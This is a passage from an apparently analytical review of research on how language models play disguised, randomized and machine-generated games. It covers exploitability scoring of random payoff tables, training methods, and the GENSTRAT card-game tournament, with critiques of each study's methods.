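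One disguise replaced the piles with light bulbs that players dim, another had players build the piles up to a target size, and a third replaced them with characters escaping across a grid. Most models still played almost perfectly. They had the most trouble with building up the piles, which lowered GPT-OSS's share of optimal moves from 98% to 92% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 100% to 95%. The three strongest models made almost no mistakes in any version.

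These results are weaker evidence about recall, because the models usually recognized Nim. Even in the version with growing piles, the two lowest recognition rates were 71% for GLM-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.4. A model that recognizes Nim can apply the binary rule from memory while still calculating from the current piles, as a student would.

Rada and Lisý tested models on undisguised Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all 10 games against an opponent that moved at random, but lost all 10 against one that ran 5,000 random simulations per move. The models made about 10 moves per game before losing, while a game between perfect players lasts 41 moves, at least 20 by each player.

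Ten games per model is a small sample, and there was no human comparison, but 30 defeats leave little doubt that the models were the weaker side. Connect Four is famous, so familiarity alone was not enough to make these models play it well. It has far too many positions for a model to rely on having seen each one, and looking several moves ahead is harder than in tic-tac-toe. Poor play at a well-known game could therefore come from weak recall, weak reasoning, or both.

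### New stories around the same decisions

The river version shows that changing a game's story can hurt performance more than changing its numbers. Two other studies from 2026 kept a task's structure and changed its story, but neither directly measured whether players still chose the best moves.

In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigations, into a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft in a mansion. Each had four stages, and the agent could read documents, talk to people, run tests or move to another location. It could use each source only once per stage and had a limited number of turns. Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B completed 1,890 runs in total.

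All three models changed their behavior in the same way. Reading made up 52% to 63% of their actions in the computer story and 21% to 27% in the medical one. Talking made up 6% to 8% in the computer story and 29% to 39% in the medical one. They ran the most tests in the crime story. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues replaced the action verbs with codes such as "ACTION_ALPHA". The differences remained, so the story itself must have influenced the choices, not just the words for the actions.

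The researchers argue that these habits often hurt performance. In the medical story, more talking correlated with less success for GPT-4o (−0.29) and GPT-OSS (−0.13), but with more success for Llama (+0.18). In the crime story, more testing correlated with less success for GPT-OSS (−0.25) and Llama (−0.14), while GPT-4o showed almost no correlation (+0.04). In the computer story, however, more reading correlated with more success (0.32 to 0.35).

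These correlations are weak and don't show that the habits caused the failures. For instance, an agent may talk to more people because it is already stuck. The documents and characters also differed between stories, so the most useful source may have differed too. Wang and colleagues don't report a success rate for each story, which would show more directly whether the models investigated some cases better than others. Since the tasks have no opponent, they test decisions under a changed story but not strategic reasoning.

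In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) included an opponent. Their main experiments, which a later section covers, compare what models state about a game with what their internal activity contains. In an appendix, they rewrote repeated two-by-two games as meetings between chief executives, with wording very close to the 2023 business story. They kept the same payoffs, record of earlier rounds and goal of earning the most points.

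The new wording did not consistently reduce the models' accuracy on tests of whether they knew the game's equilibrium or what kind of opponent they faced. The main exception was that smaller models became much worse at estimating how often the opponent chose each action. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the irrelevant detail leaves these models less capacity for the game itself. The experiment measured what the models could infer, not how well they played, but a player who misjudges an opponent's habits can't reliably choose the best response.

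### Which disguises hurt which models?

Removing the name and changing the markers barely affected how well any of the nine models played tic-tac-toe. The sum-to-30 version hurt GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS most, while the river story hurt Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro played perfectly throughout, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash came close.

Some of these failures may come from trouble following the new rules rather than from poor strategy. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested rule-following separately in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*. They gave models the rules of 35 games in a formal logical language, followed by five moves for each player, and asked for the exact resulting position. They then replaced meaningful terms such as "cell" and "capture" with random strings, numbered placeholders or unrelated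 everyday words. The table shows how often the models got the whole position right.

| Model | Original terms | Random strings | Placeholders | Everyday words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 64% | 58% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 41% | 43% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39% | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the overall loss mild, which fits Gemini 2.5 Pro with random strings but not GPT-OSS, which could hardly do the task without the familiar terms. Unrelated everyday words were hardest for every model, probably because their usual meanings conflicted with their roles in the rules. The reversed Rock-Paper-Scissors game created a similar conflict and also caused large losses. A disguise that contradicts what a model has learned can therefore be harder than one that contains nothing familiar.

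Testing any one disguise alone would have missed some of the models' weaknesses. A researcher who used only the sum-to-30 disguise would have concluded that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 could play tic-tac-toe in any form, but they lost more than half their games in another version.

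## Can models solve payoff tables filled with random numbers?

Unlike a disguised game, a table of random numbers usually has no known game underneath it. If a program draws new numbers for each question, a model can't have memorized the answer, though it may have learned a method for finding it. Nie, Luo and colleagues used such tables in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (May 2026). They conclude that success on famous games "reflects semantic recall, not computation", but that training can teach a model to compute approximate equilibria.

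### Exploitability: how far an answer is from equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, one number per cell is enough, because whatever Player 1 receives, Player 2 pays. This example is a textbook exercise that Claude solved correctly, with its steps written out, in *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025):

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | 5 | 6 |
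| **Player 1: bottom** | 7 | 4 |

In equilibrium, Player 1 chooses the top row three quarters of the time and Player 2 chooses the left column half the time. Player 1 then receives 5.5 on average.

Exploitability measures how much the two players could gain in total if each switched to a best response while the other's strategy stayed fixed. Suppose both players choose between their two options with equal probability. Player 1 gets 5.5 on average from either row, so switching gains nothing. Player 2 loses 5.5 on average, but would lose 6 by always choosing left and 5 by always choosing right, so switching to right gains 0.5. The exploitability is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

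In general, let *A* be the table and let *p* and *q* be the two players' probabilities. Player 1 could gain max(*Aq*) − *pAq*, where max(*Aq*) is the average payoff of the best row against *q*. Player 2 could save *pAq* − min(*pA*), where min(*pA*) is the average cost of the cheapest column against *p*. The term *pAq* cancels when we add the two, which leaves

exploitability = max(*Aq*) − min(*pA*).

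This is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

Nie and colleagues divide the result by twice the table's range, the difference between its largest and smallest numbers. Here the range is 7 − 4 = 3, so we divide by 6. An answer passes if the normalized result is below 0.10:

| Answer | Best Player 1 could get | Least Player 2 could pay | Exploitability | Normalized | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
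| Always top, always left | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0.33 | No |
| Always top, always right | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.17 | No |
| Both mix evenly | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Top ¾, left ½ (equilibrium) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The threshold is lenient enough that mixing evenly passes here, although Player 1 should choose top 75% of the time. The normalized score can't exceed 0.5, because exploitability can't exceed the table's range, although the paper describes the scale as running from 0 to 1. An answer can therefore pass with up to a fifth of the greatest possible exploitability.

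### The test and the untrained model's results

For each question, a program filled a square table with whole numbers from −9 to 9 and rescaled them. The table had no story, game name or meaningful action labels. The model had to reply only with a list of probabilities for each player, in JSON format. Because the model only had to state the probabilities, this test avoids a problem that *Failure to Mix* (2025) found in matching pennies, where models worked out the right mix but didn't play it.

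Most of the experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with 9 billion parameters. Nie and colleagues gave it 50 tables of each size and sampled four answers per table. They counted a table as solved if the best of the four answers passed. The program picked the best answer by calculating each one's exploitability, which a user without a solver couldn't do.

The untrained model solved 34% of the 2×2 tables, 18% of the 3×3 tables and 2% of the 5×5 tables. When the prompt included three solved examples, the model solved only 10% of the 2×2 tables and 2% of the 3×3 tables.

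A simple rule did much better. A cautious player chooses the action whose worst possible result is best. In the example, top gives Player 1 at least 5, while bottom could give only 4, so a cautious Player 1 always chooses top. A cautious Player 2 always chooses right, where Player 2 loses at most 6. The rule fails in this example, but it solved 72% of the 2×2 tables, 74% of the 3×3 tables and 28% of the 5×5 tables.

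The cautious rule does well on 2×2 tables because most of them have a pure equilibrium, which the rule always finds. If the four numbers are all different, a table lacks a pure equilibrium only when its two largest numbers are diagonally opposite. The second-largest number is equally likely to be in any of the other three cells, and only one of those is diagonal to the largest, so two thirds of the tables have a pure equilibrium. In some of the others, the cautious choices come close enough to pass.

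### Two ways of training a model to solve the tables

Nie and colleagues then trained the model on 2×2 and 3×3 tables only, and tested it on tables of up to 7×7. They adjusted a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.65% of the model's total, and used two methods:

- **Fine-tuning on solutions.** The researchers solved each training table exactly by linear programming, a standard mathematical method, and trained the model to reproduce the solution.
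- **Reward training.** The model never saw a solution. It gave eight answers to each table, and the training made the less exploitable ones more likely.

The table below shows the share of payoff tables solved, averaged over three training runs for each method. The rows marked "first answer" count only the first of the four samples. The cautious rule and equal probabilities always give the same answer to a given payoff table, so they get only one attempt.

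| Player | 2×2 | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 | 6×6 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, best of four | 34% | 18% | 20% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Equal probabilities | 18% | 4% | 16% | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| Cautious rule | 72% | 74% | 38% | 28% | 28% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned, best of four | 100% | 97% | 78% | 61% | 50% | 32% |
| Fine-tuned, first answer | 100% | 84% | 49% | 33% | 23% | 12% |
| Reward-trained, best of four | 85% | 66% | 50% | 37% | 29% | 18% |
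| Reward-trained, first answer | 77% | 50% | 31% | 21% | 11% | 7% |

Fine-tuning raised success on 5×5 tables from 2% to 61%, although the model had never trained on a table of that size. A second model, Llama-3-8B, also reached 61% after the same kind of training. Reward training averaged 37% across three runs, which scored 58%, 40% and 14%.

Nie and colleagues' claim that both methods beat the cautious rule on 5×5 tables holds only when the model gets four attempts and a program picks the best one. On first answers, the fine-tuned model scored 33% against the rule's 28%, a gap too small to mean much with 50 tables. The reward-trained model scored 21% and did worse than the rule at every size except 2×2. The clearest evidence that fine-tuning taught the model something beyond this rule is that the fine-tuned model solved every 2×2 table on its first answer, including those that need a mixed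 strategy.

The researchers had a reason to expect reward training to carry over better to new kinds of tables. If every number in a table changes by at most *ε*, the average payoff of each row and column also changes by at most *ε*, so the exploitability of a given answer changes by at most 2*ε*. The exact solution, however, can change abruptly. In matching pennies with a stake of *ε*, the solution is an even mix of heads and tails for any positive *ε*, but at *ε* = 0 every strategy is an equilibrium, and a typical solver would return "always heads". A model trained to imitate solutions has to learn such jumps, while one trained on exploitability gets a smoother signal.

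Reward training did not reliably outperform fine-tuning. On 8×8 tables with numbers drawn from a bell curve, one reward-trained model solved 83% and one fine-tuned model solved 50%. In a repeat test with 100 tables and three training runs per method, fine-tuning averaged 49% and reward training 36%, with large differences between the reward-trained runs.

### Checks that the trained models were computing something

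Nie and colleagues first changed the tables in ways that preserve the solutions. Reordering the rows and columns changed the trained model's normalized score by an average of 0.019 to 0.054. Rescaling the numbers or adding a constant changed it by 0.029 to 0.044. They cite these small differences as evidence that the model learned a genuine method.

These changes are small, but the largest is about half the size of the gap between a perfect answer and a failing one. As with other consistency tests, a model could also pass by ignoring the numbers, in this case by always giving equal probabilities. The fine-tuned model can't have done that, because it solved all of the 2×2 tables, while equal probabilities solved only 18% of them.

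A more demanding check hid small games inside large tables. The researchers took a 3×3 game and added rows and columns that neither player should use, until the table was as large as 12×12 or more. Here is the same idea on a smaller scale, with one row and one column added to the earlier example:

| | Left | Right | New column |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| **Bottom** | 7 | 4 | 8 |
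| **New row** | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Like the "stall" action described earlier, the new row always gives Player 1 a lower payoff than the original actions. Once that row is ruled out, the new column is always worse for Player 2 than left or right, so the original equilibrium is unchanged.

For comparison, the researchers also put 3×3 games in the corner of tables filled with random numbers. The next table shows success on 12×12 tables in a single run of each method:

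| Model | 3×3 game with useless actions added | 3×3 game with random numbers added | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned | 100% | 6% | 2% |
| Reward-trained | 90% | 2% | 4% |

Over three runs, the fine-tuned models solved 95% of the games with useless actions added, and 97% when the tables grew to 20×20. The models can therefore solve a large table if the game inside it is small.

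The random version doesn't rule out a shortcut in which the model recognizes the small block and solves only that, although Nie and colleagues say it does. Random additions change the equilibrium, so a model that took this shortcut would fail on the whole table, as the trained models did. If the original game always occupied the top-left corner, a model could solve the hidden games by ignoring everything else, without identifying the other actions as useless.

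Shuffling the rows and columns of the padded tables would test this. The researchers ran a shuffling test but don't say whether it included these tables. The results still show that a trained model can solve a 3×3 game and give the other nine actions a probability near zero, but they are weaker evidence that it rules out those actions for the right reason.

### Why the trained models fail on dense 12×12 tables

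The fine-tuned models solved about 1% of 12×12 tables made entirely of random numbers. Prompt length can't be the main reason for the failures, because success stayed at 83% when Nie and colleagues padded 3×3 questions with irrelevant text to the length of 12×12 ones.

Random tables are mathematically much harder to solve than the padded tables, in which each player uses at most three actions. *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games* (2026) explains that when the payoffs are independent draws from a continuous range, the equilibrium is almost always unique and both players use the same number of actions. In a large random table, that number is usually around half of those available. If each player uses six of twelve actions, there are 924 possible sets of six for each player and 853,776 combinations of the two. After finding the right combination, a player still has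 to solve a system of equations for the probabilities, which are generally unequal.

Models also have trouble writing out the answer. Training some models on tables from 3×3 to 5×5 raised their success on 7×7 tables from 32% to 62%, but on 12×12 tables they no longer produced any valid lists of twelve probabilities. Quadrupling the size of the trained part of the model did not produce any valid answers on 12×12 tables either.

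The paper's label for the 12×12 failure, an "output-interface" failure, describes only some of the models. The model trained on 2×2 and 3×3 tables gave valid answers to 99% of the 12×12 tables but solved almost none. The researchers also trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering. When trained on tables of up to 5×5, these models gave valid answers to 93% of the 12×12 tables but solved only 4%, so most of their failures were valid answers with bad strategies.

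On some other kinds of table, the trained models did worse than a rule that ignores the payoffs and gives every action the same probability. On 15×15 tables filled with numbers drawn from a bell curve, this rule passed 93% of the time, compared with 20% for the fine-tuned model and 27% for the reward-trained model. In large tables, the average payoffs of the rows and columns tend to be close together, so neither player can gain much by switching from equal probabilities. A bell curve also produces a few extreme numbers, which widen the range that the score divides by and make the test easier to pass. A high score on a large table therefore may not mean that a model has solved it, and researchers need to report how simple rules do on the same tables.

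### Does the untrained model only recall?

The untrained model's scores of 34%, 18% and 2% on random games are the paper's main evidence that success on famous games comes from recall. This evidence supports the claim only if the same model does well on famous games under the same conditions. Nie and colleagues write that it has "perfect accuracy on textbook games", but they don't describe a test of this. They don't list the games, prompts or number of attempts, and their results table contains only random games. The earlier work they cite on famous games used other models that could write out their reasoning. The paper shows low scores on random games but doesn't document a drop from famous games to random ones.

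Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested the same four open models on the Prisoner's Dilemma, as described earlier, and on 48 random 2×2 games. The models played each random game for 50 rounds, with "Circle" and "Square" as the actions. Qwen2.5-72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% of these games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none. No model played close to an equilibrium in any of the twelve games that have only a mixed equilibrium.

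Those scores are low too, but models didn't always play better in the famous game. Qwen2.5-72B always cooperated in the named Prisoner's Dilemma but cooperated at most 1% of the time in six random games with the same structure, so it played closer to equilibrium without the familiar words. The scores also depended on how the researchers sampled the answers. When Llama-3-8B always gave its most likely answer, its share of near-equilibrium games rose from 8% to 46%.

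The demand for JSON alone is another possible explanation for the low scores in the May 2026 test. Qwen, the team at Alibaba that developed Qwen3.5-9B, states that the model thinks before answering by default. It scores about 83% on problems from HMMT, a difficult mathematics competition, and Qwen recommends asking for step-by-step reasoning on mathematical problems. A model of that ability would probably manage the formula for a 2×2 table with no pure equilibrium if it could write down the steps. With *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, Player 1 chooses top with probability

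(*d* − *c*) / (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*).

In the earlier example, this probability is (4 − 7) / (5 − 6 − 7 + 4) = ¾. A model allowed to write only JSON must check for a pure equilibrium and calculate both players' probabilities before it writes the first number.

Other studies, including the early *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), have found that strict formats can hurt reasoning a great deal. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave four models 100 hard competition problems. Asking for the solution in a detailed JSON layout lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 62% to 34% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 89% to 53%, though Haiku often failed because it ran out of space. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 89%. GPT-4o-mini and Haiku recovered most of the loss when they reasoned freely first and then converted their answers to JSON.

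That JSON layout still had room for the steps of the solution, while the one for the payoff tables held only two lists of numbers. In a closer comparison, Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer through a function call (structured data sent to a program). The model usually wrote no reasoning first, and its score fell from 60% to 10%. Because the models and problems were different, we can't use these results to estimate how much the format lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score, but they do show that a model can fail at a task it is able to do when the answer format leaves no room for reasoning.

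Qwen3-32B, a larger model, solved none of the random 2×2 tables, but only 8% of its answers across all table sizes were valid. Nie and colleagues sensibly don't treat this as a test of its reasoning, especially as it got 99% of the plain tables in *TMGBench* right. They don't report how many of the untrained 9B model's answers were valid, so its low scores may also be due to invalid answers.

The untrained 9B model solved 34% of the 2×2 tables, fewer than random guessing could have solved. Two thirds of tables have a pure equilibrium, and a player who names one cell at random in each of four attempts would find it 68% of the time. That player would therefore solve at least 46% of all the tables. The model may have given invalid answers or repeated the same wrong one, but neither would show that it was reciting a textbook solution.

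But the format can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned model solved every 2×2 table in the same format. A 9-billion-parameter model can therefore learn to do this calculation without writing out the steps. The model without fine-tuning hadn't learned to do that, but it may still have been able to solve the tables by writing out the steps.

The drop from 34% to 10% with solved examples is also ambiguous. Nie and colleagues suggest that the examples led the model to match templates instead of calculating. But *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that solved examples also lowered the scores of five reasoning-trained models on competition mathematics and science questions. In some cases, a model treated a similar-looking problem as the same one and copied steps from the example. The model failed to adapt, but it was copying from its prompt rather than recalling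 a textbook answer from training.

The most useful missing result is the untrained model's score on small tables when it can reason first. The researchers tried a prompt that gave the model room for intermediate steps, but they report its score only for 12×12 tables, where it solved 4%. Even models trained on exact solutions almost always fail at that size, so we can't tell much from this score about whether the untrained model could have solved a 2×2 table with room to work.

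## How do models play games that no one has seen before?

A payoff table filled with random numbers has a new answer but poses the same kind of problem, a single choice with every payoff visible. If a program also generates the rules, a model has to read rules it has never seen, track what has happened, plan several moves ahead and often guess what the opponent is holding. General game playing means playing unfamiliar games from their rules alone. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), language models write search programs that play the games, whereas in the studies below the models play or judge the games themselves.

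A model can't have stored the solution to a game that a program has just generated, as with random payoff tables. But it can still use general strategic knowledge, such as the advice to fold a weak hand. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) accept this in *GENSTRAT*, the largest of these studies, because they want to measure how models transfer such knowledge to new games. A game can also be new only on the surface, like the versions of tic-tac-toe in which players pick numbers, so researchers need to check how new their games are.

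### Famous, obscure and machine-written games

Early tests used published games. *GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used ten well-known ones, including tic-tac-toe, Nim and a simple form of poker. In the games without chance or hidden information, models almost always lost to a standard search program. As with the Connect Four losses described earlier, they lost even though the games were well known. If they had done well, it would have been hard to tell whether they were reasoning or reciting known strategies.

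For *GameBench*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) chose nine less common games, such as *Santorini* and *Hive*, for which they knew of no published strategy guides. GPT-4 rated below a random player when it answered directly, but above one when it wrote out its reasoning. The low rating came largely from one or two games. Costarelli and colleagues attribute it to *Sea Battle*, but their tables show GPT-4 scoring zero in *Air, Land, Sea*. When they questioned GPT-4, they found that it already knew the games and their rules, but they couldn't tell whether it had seen strategy advice for them.

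In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 invent 1,000 games and write the rules and code for each. The researchers then trained a program to play each game by competing against itself. They discarded games that crashed, never ended or didn't produce one version of the program that was clearly stronger than another. In each of the 126 remaining games, the language models played against the weaker version, which the stronger version beat 91% of the time on average.

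In *Isolation*, one of these games, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, and no one may claim a square next to a claimed one. A player with no legal move loses. The first player can always win by claiming square 7 and then mirroring the opponent, answering 2 with 12 or 5 with 9. The mirror square is always legal, so the opponent runs out of moves first. A model that had never seen *Isolation* could still know this trick from other games.

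GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models without reasoning training won 7% to 10% of their games. Among the reasoning-trained models, o3-mini won 31%, DeepSeek R1 33% and o1 36%. But the models without reasoning training replied with only the number of their move, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training alone, just as it didn't with the JSON-only answers to random payoff tables. The leaderboard also has no random player, so we can't tell whether 7% is better than chance.

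A model asked for new games may not produce them. When Verma and colleagues had GPT-4o write 1,000 games, only ten passed the same checks, and eight of those were nearly identical to tic-tac-toe.

### Judging a new game before playing it

A player who understands a new game should be able to say who is likely to win it. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models and more than 450 people to judge 121 variants of tic-tac-toe, most of them new. The variants changed the board, the number of pieces needed in a row or the rules for one of the players. For 78 of the games, the researchers could calculate or closely estimate the result of perfect play.

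GPT-5's average predictions explained 82% of the variation in those results, compared with 62% for people's predictions. GPT-4's direct answers explained 31%, less than the 39% explained by an estimate made by simulating random moves.

One variant shows what a good judgment requires. On a 5×5 board, three in a row wins, but the first player may win only on a diagonal. This sounds like a serious handicap, yet the first player wins in three moves:

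1. The first player takes the center. Two long diagonals cross there, and the opponent's reply can block at most one of them.
2. The first player takes a square next to the center on the other diagonal. A piece at either end of this pair would now complete three in a row.
3. The opponent can block only one end and has just two pieces on the board, so the first player completes the row at the other end.

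On a scale from −1 (the first player loses) to 1 (the first player wins), people rated this game 0.12 on average. GPT-5 rated it −0.63 with low reasoning effort, −0.21 with medium and 1.00 with high. Collins and colleagues list it among the games where effort changed GPT-5's answer most, so it isn't typical. But the ratings suggest that GPT-5 judged the game by how the handicap sounds when it reasoned less, and found the winning line only when it reasoned for longer.

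The researchers also had o3 classify the written reasoning of three other models. When judging who would win, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the game with a known one in 77% to 83% of cases. They played out moves less often, in 15%, 35% and 44% of cases respectively. The models that played out moves more often also made better predictions, though with three models this could be a coincidence. Comparing a game with a known one is neither recalling an answer nor calculating one, and it fails when a small change in the rules matters a lot, as in the 5×5 game.

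### How GENSTRAT makes a game

Shadarevian and colleagues wanted games that are new, hard and easy to vary. Their generator uses standard parts to assemble two-player card games with betting. It samples a deck, a hand size, and a sequence of phases in which players bet, bid in auctions, choose actions simultaneously or look at hidden cards. It also samples conditions that determine which phases happen. Each part has its own rule text, so the generator can write the rulebook as it builds the game.

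Many random combinations make bad games. The program simulates 2,000 deals of each game with random players. It rejects the game if players average more than ten moves each, if one seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner, or if too many of the game's conditions or phases hardly matter. Of 12,351 games, 2,000 passed. The researchers chose 50 that were as different from each other as possible.

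One of them, number 4643, uses eight cards: the 10, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player starts with 10 chips, puts 3 in the pot and receives three cards. There are up to two rounds of betting. Before the second round, each player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip, and then both players draw a card. In later phases, the players may have to choose "press", "hold" or "bluff" simultaneously and may get a chance to swap cards.

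The hand with the higher total at the end wins. A jack counts 11, a queen 12 and a king 13, but each king subtracts 3 points and a pair of jacks adds 3. A king is therefore worth 10, the same as the lowest card in the deck, and a pair of jacks (25) beats a pair of queens (24). A player who relied on the usual ranking of cards would overrate kings.

The deck has only eight cards. After the draw, each player holds four and the deck is empty, so each can work out the opponent's whole hand. There is no bet between the peek and the draw, so a player who has counted the cards has no reason to pay for the peek. No poker guide contains this advice, because it follows only from the rules of this game.

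The researchers describe each game by five measures, which they calculate by simulating simple players:

- **State space:** how many different situations players can face.
- **Temporal contingency:** how much the comparison between actions depends on later play and unseen cards.
- **Opponent dependence:** how much that comparison depends on who the opponent is.
- **Information:** how much a player gains by taking its own cards into account when planning.
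- **Precision:** how much a player loses by choosing a neighboring action instead of the best one, such as a slightly different bet.

Temporal contingency doesn't measure only planning. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that a one-move game in which the player guesses a hidden coin would get the highest possible score.

### The tournament

Twelve models played 40,412 matches of one deal each. Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September. In every matchup, the two models played the same deal twice with their seats swapped, so neither benefited from the better seat. The models saw the rulebook, the events a player could observe and a list of legal actions. They had no memory of earlier deals and didn't know whom they were playing.

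The difference between two models' ratings estimates the average margin between them, which is the chips one gains minus the chips the other gains. A model that wins 3 chips from its opponent has a margin of 6.

| Model | Rating, all 50 games | 95% interval | Rating, eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 | 1.22 |
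| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | 0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 | 1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 | 1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 | −1.07 |
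| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 | −1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 | −4.05 |

The top four are too close to rank with confidence, especially because the September models played only three to five opponents each. Llama 3.3 accounts for much of the spread. Without it, the best and worst models are about 1.3 chips apart.

The spread grows from 3.3 chips over all 50 games to 5.6 on the eight hardest. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers built their measure of hardness from how the models' results varied. But when they picked the eight games with the most temporal contingency, without using any results, the spread was still 5.2. Some of the increase reflects larger stakes. After adjusting for how much the payoffs vary under random play, the spread on the hardest games is 1.35 times the overall spread, compared with 1.7 times in raw chips.

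Reading the rules was part of the difficulty, at least for Llama, the weakest model. The rulebooks run from about 8,600 to almost 39,000 characters, and their length explains more than half of Llama's extra losses in games with many possible situations. Of the 50 rulebooks, 34 left out or misstated a detail, and a programming error affected about 1% of matches. But both players always read the same text, and when the researchers corrected the rules and reran the games most likely to be affected, no model moved by more than one rank.

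### Playing against a perfect opponent

A tournament only ranks models against each other. To compare them with perfect play, Shadarevian and colleagues computed an equilibrium for 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against it. In a two-player zero-sum game, no one can beat an equilibrium player on average if both players take each seat equally often, so the best a model can do on average is break even.

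The five strongest models lost an average of 0.004 chips per deal, with an interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28. The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

This is strong evidence against recall, because these games had no published solutions to memorize. It doesn't show that the models played an equilibrium, since a player who always chooses rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors also breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy. A different opponent might still exploit the models.

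The researchers also examined 66,306 decisions from the tournament, in 24 of the solved games. They counted a decision as optimal if no other action would have earned more, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra's decisions were optimal 99.1% of the time. Many of these decisions were easy, and even the weakest group chose an optimal action 89% of the time in the easiest games. In the hardest games that the researchers could score, that group's share fell to 69%, while GPT-6 Astra's stayed at or above 98.6% at every level of difficulty.

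The researchers could score only two of the 16 games in the hardest group, because most of the others are too large to solve on one computer. We therefore don't know how close any model comes to perfect play in the games where the models differ most.

The strongest models rarely randomized. The researchers took situations in which an equilibrium player would choose randomly between actions and gave each model the same prompt ten times. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 9% of these situations. An opponent who knew its habits in them could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal if GPT-6 Astra played perfectly everywhere else. Foster found a similar preference for a single action in matching pennies.

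A model can analyze a new game correctly and still lose chips if it misjudges its opponent. Game 4968 has just three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. In equilibrium, the player without the queen always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times out of 13. If the jack and king are equally likely, about 41% of bets are then bluffs, so calling and folding are equally good for the player with the queen. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked this out in their written reasoning. But GPT-6 Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed against Llama 3.3, which always called with the queen. GPT-6 Astra's rating in this game was −0.95, although it came first overall.

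### Does the ranking carry over to other games?

Shadarevian and colleagues next tested whether the models that played the 50 games well also played other games well. They generated ten new betting games and recorded their predictions before any model played. They also generated ten card games without betting, and used the same software to build six new games that differ more from the original 50. The table gives the rank correlation with the original leaderboard, which is 1 if the models finish in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

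| Games | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ten new betting games (compared with the predictions) | 0.96 |
| Ten card games without betting | 0.83 |
| *Hidden Agenda*, a card game with secret goals | 0.88 |
| *Market Salad*, a card-drafting game | 0.66 |
| *Declare Race*, a card game of timing and bluffing | 0.84 |
| Board game with hidden pieces | 0.79 |
| Repeated competition between two sellers | 0.78 |
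| Contract negotiation | 0.82 |
| The last six games combined | 0.95 |

The market and the negotiation aren't zero-sum, so the ranking reflects more than skill at taking chips from an opponent. In the negotiation, stronger models claimed more for themselves (0.82), but the total value the two players created followed the ranking less closely (0.54). Models also had individual strengths. Claude Fable 5.1, sixth in the original table, came first in the board game and between sixth and eighth in the three new card games.

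The ranking might only reflect which models are better at everything. To check, the researchers controlled for scores on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer. The correlation for the six games combined was still 0.90, though with ten models the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. This control helps but is incomplete, because LMArena measures how much people like a model's answers. A mathematics benchmark would have been a better control, since skill at mathematics might help a model do well in all these games.

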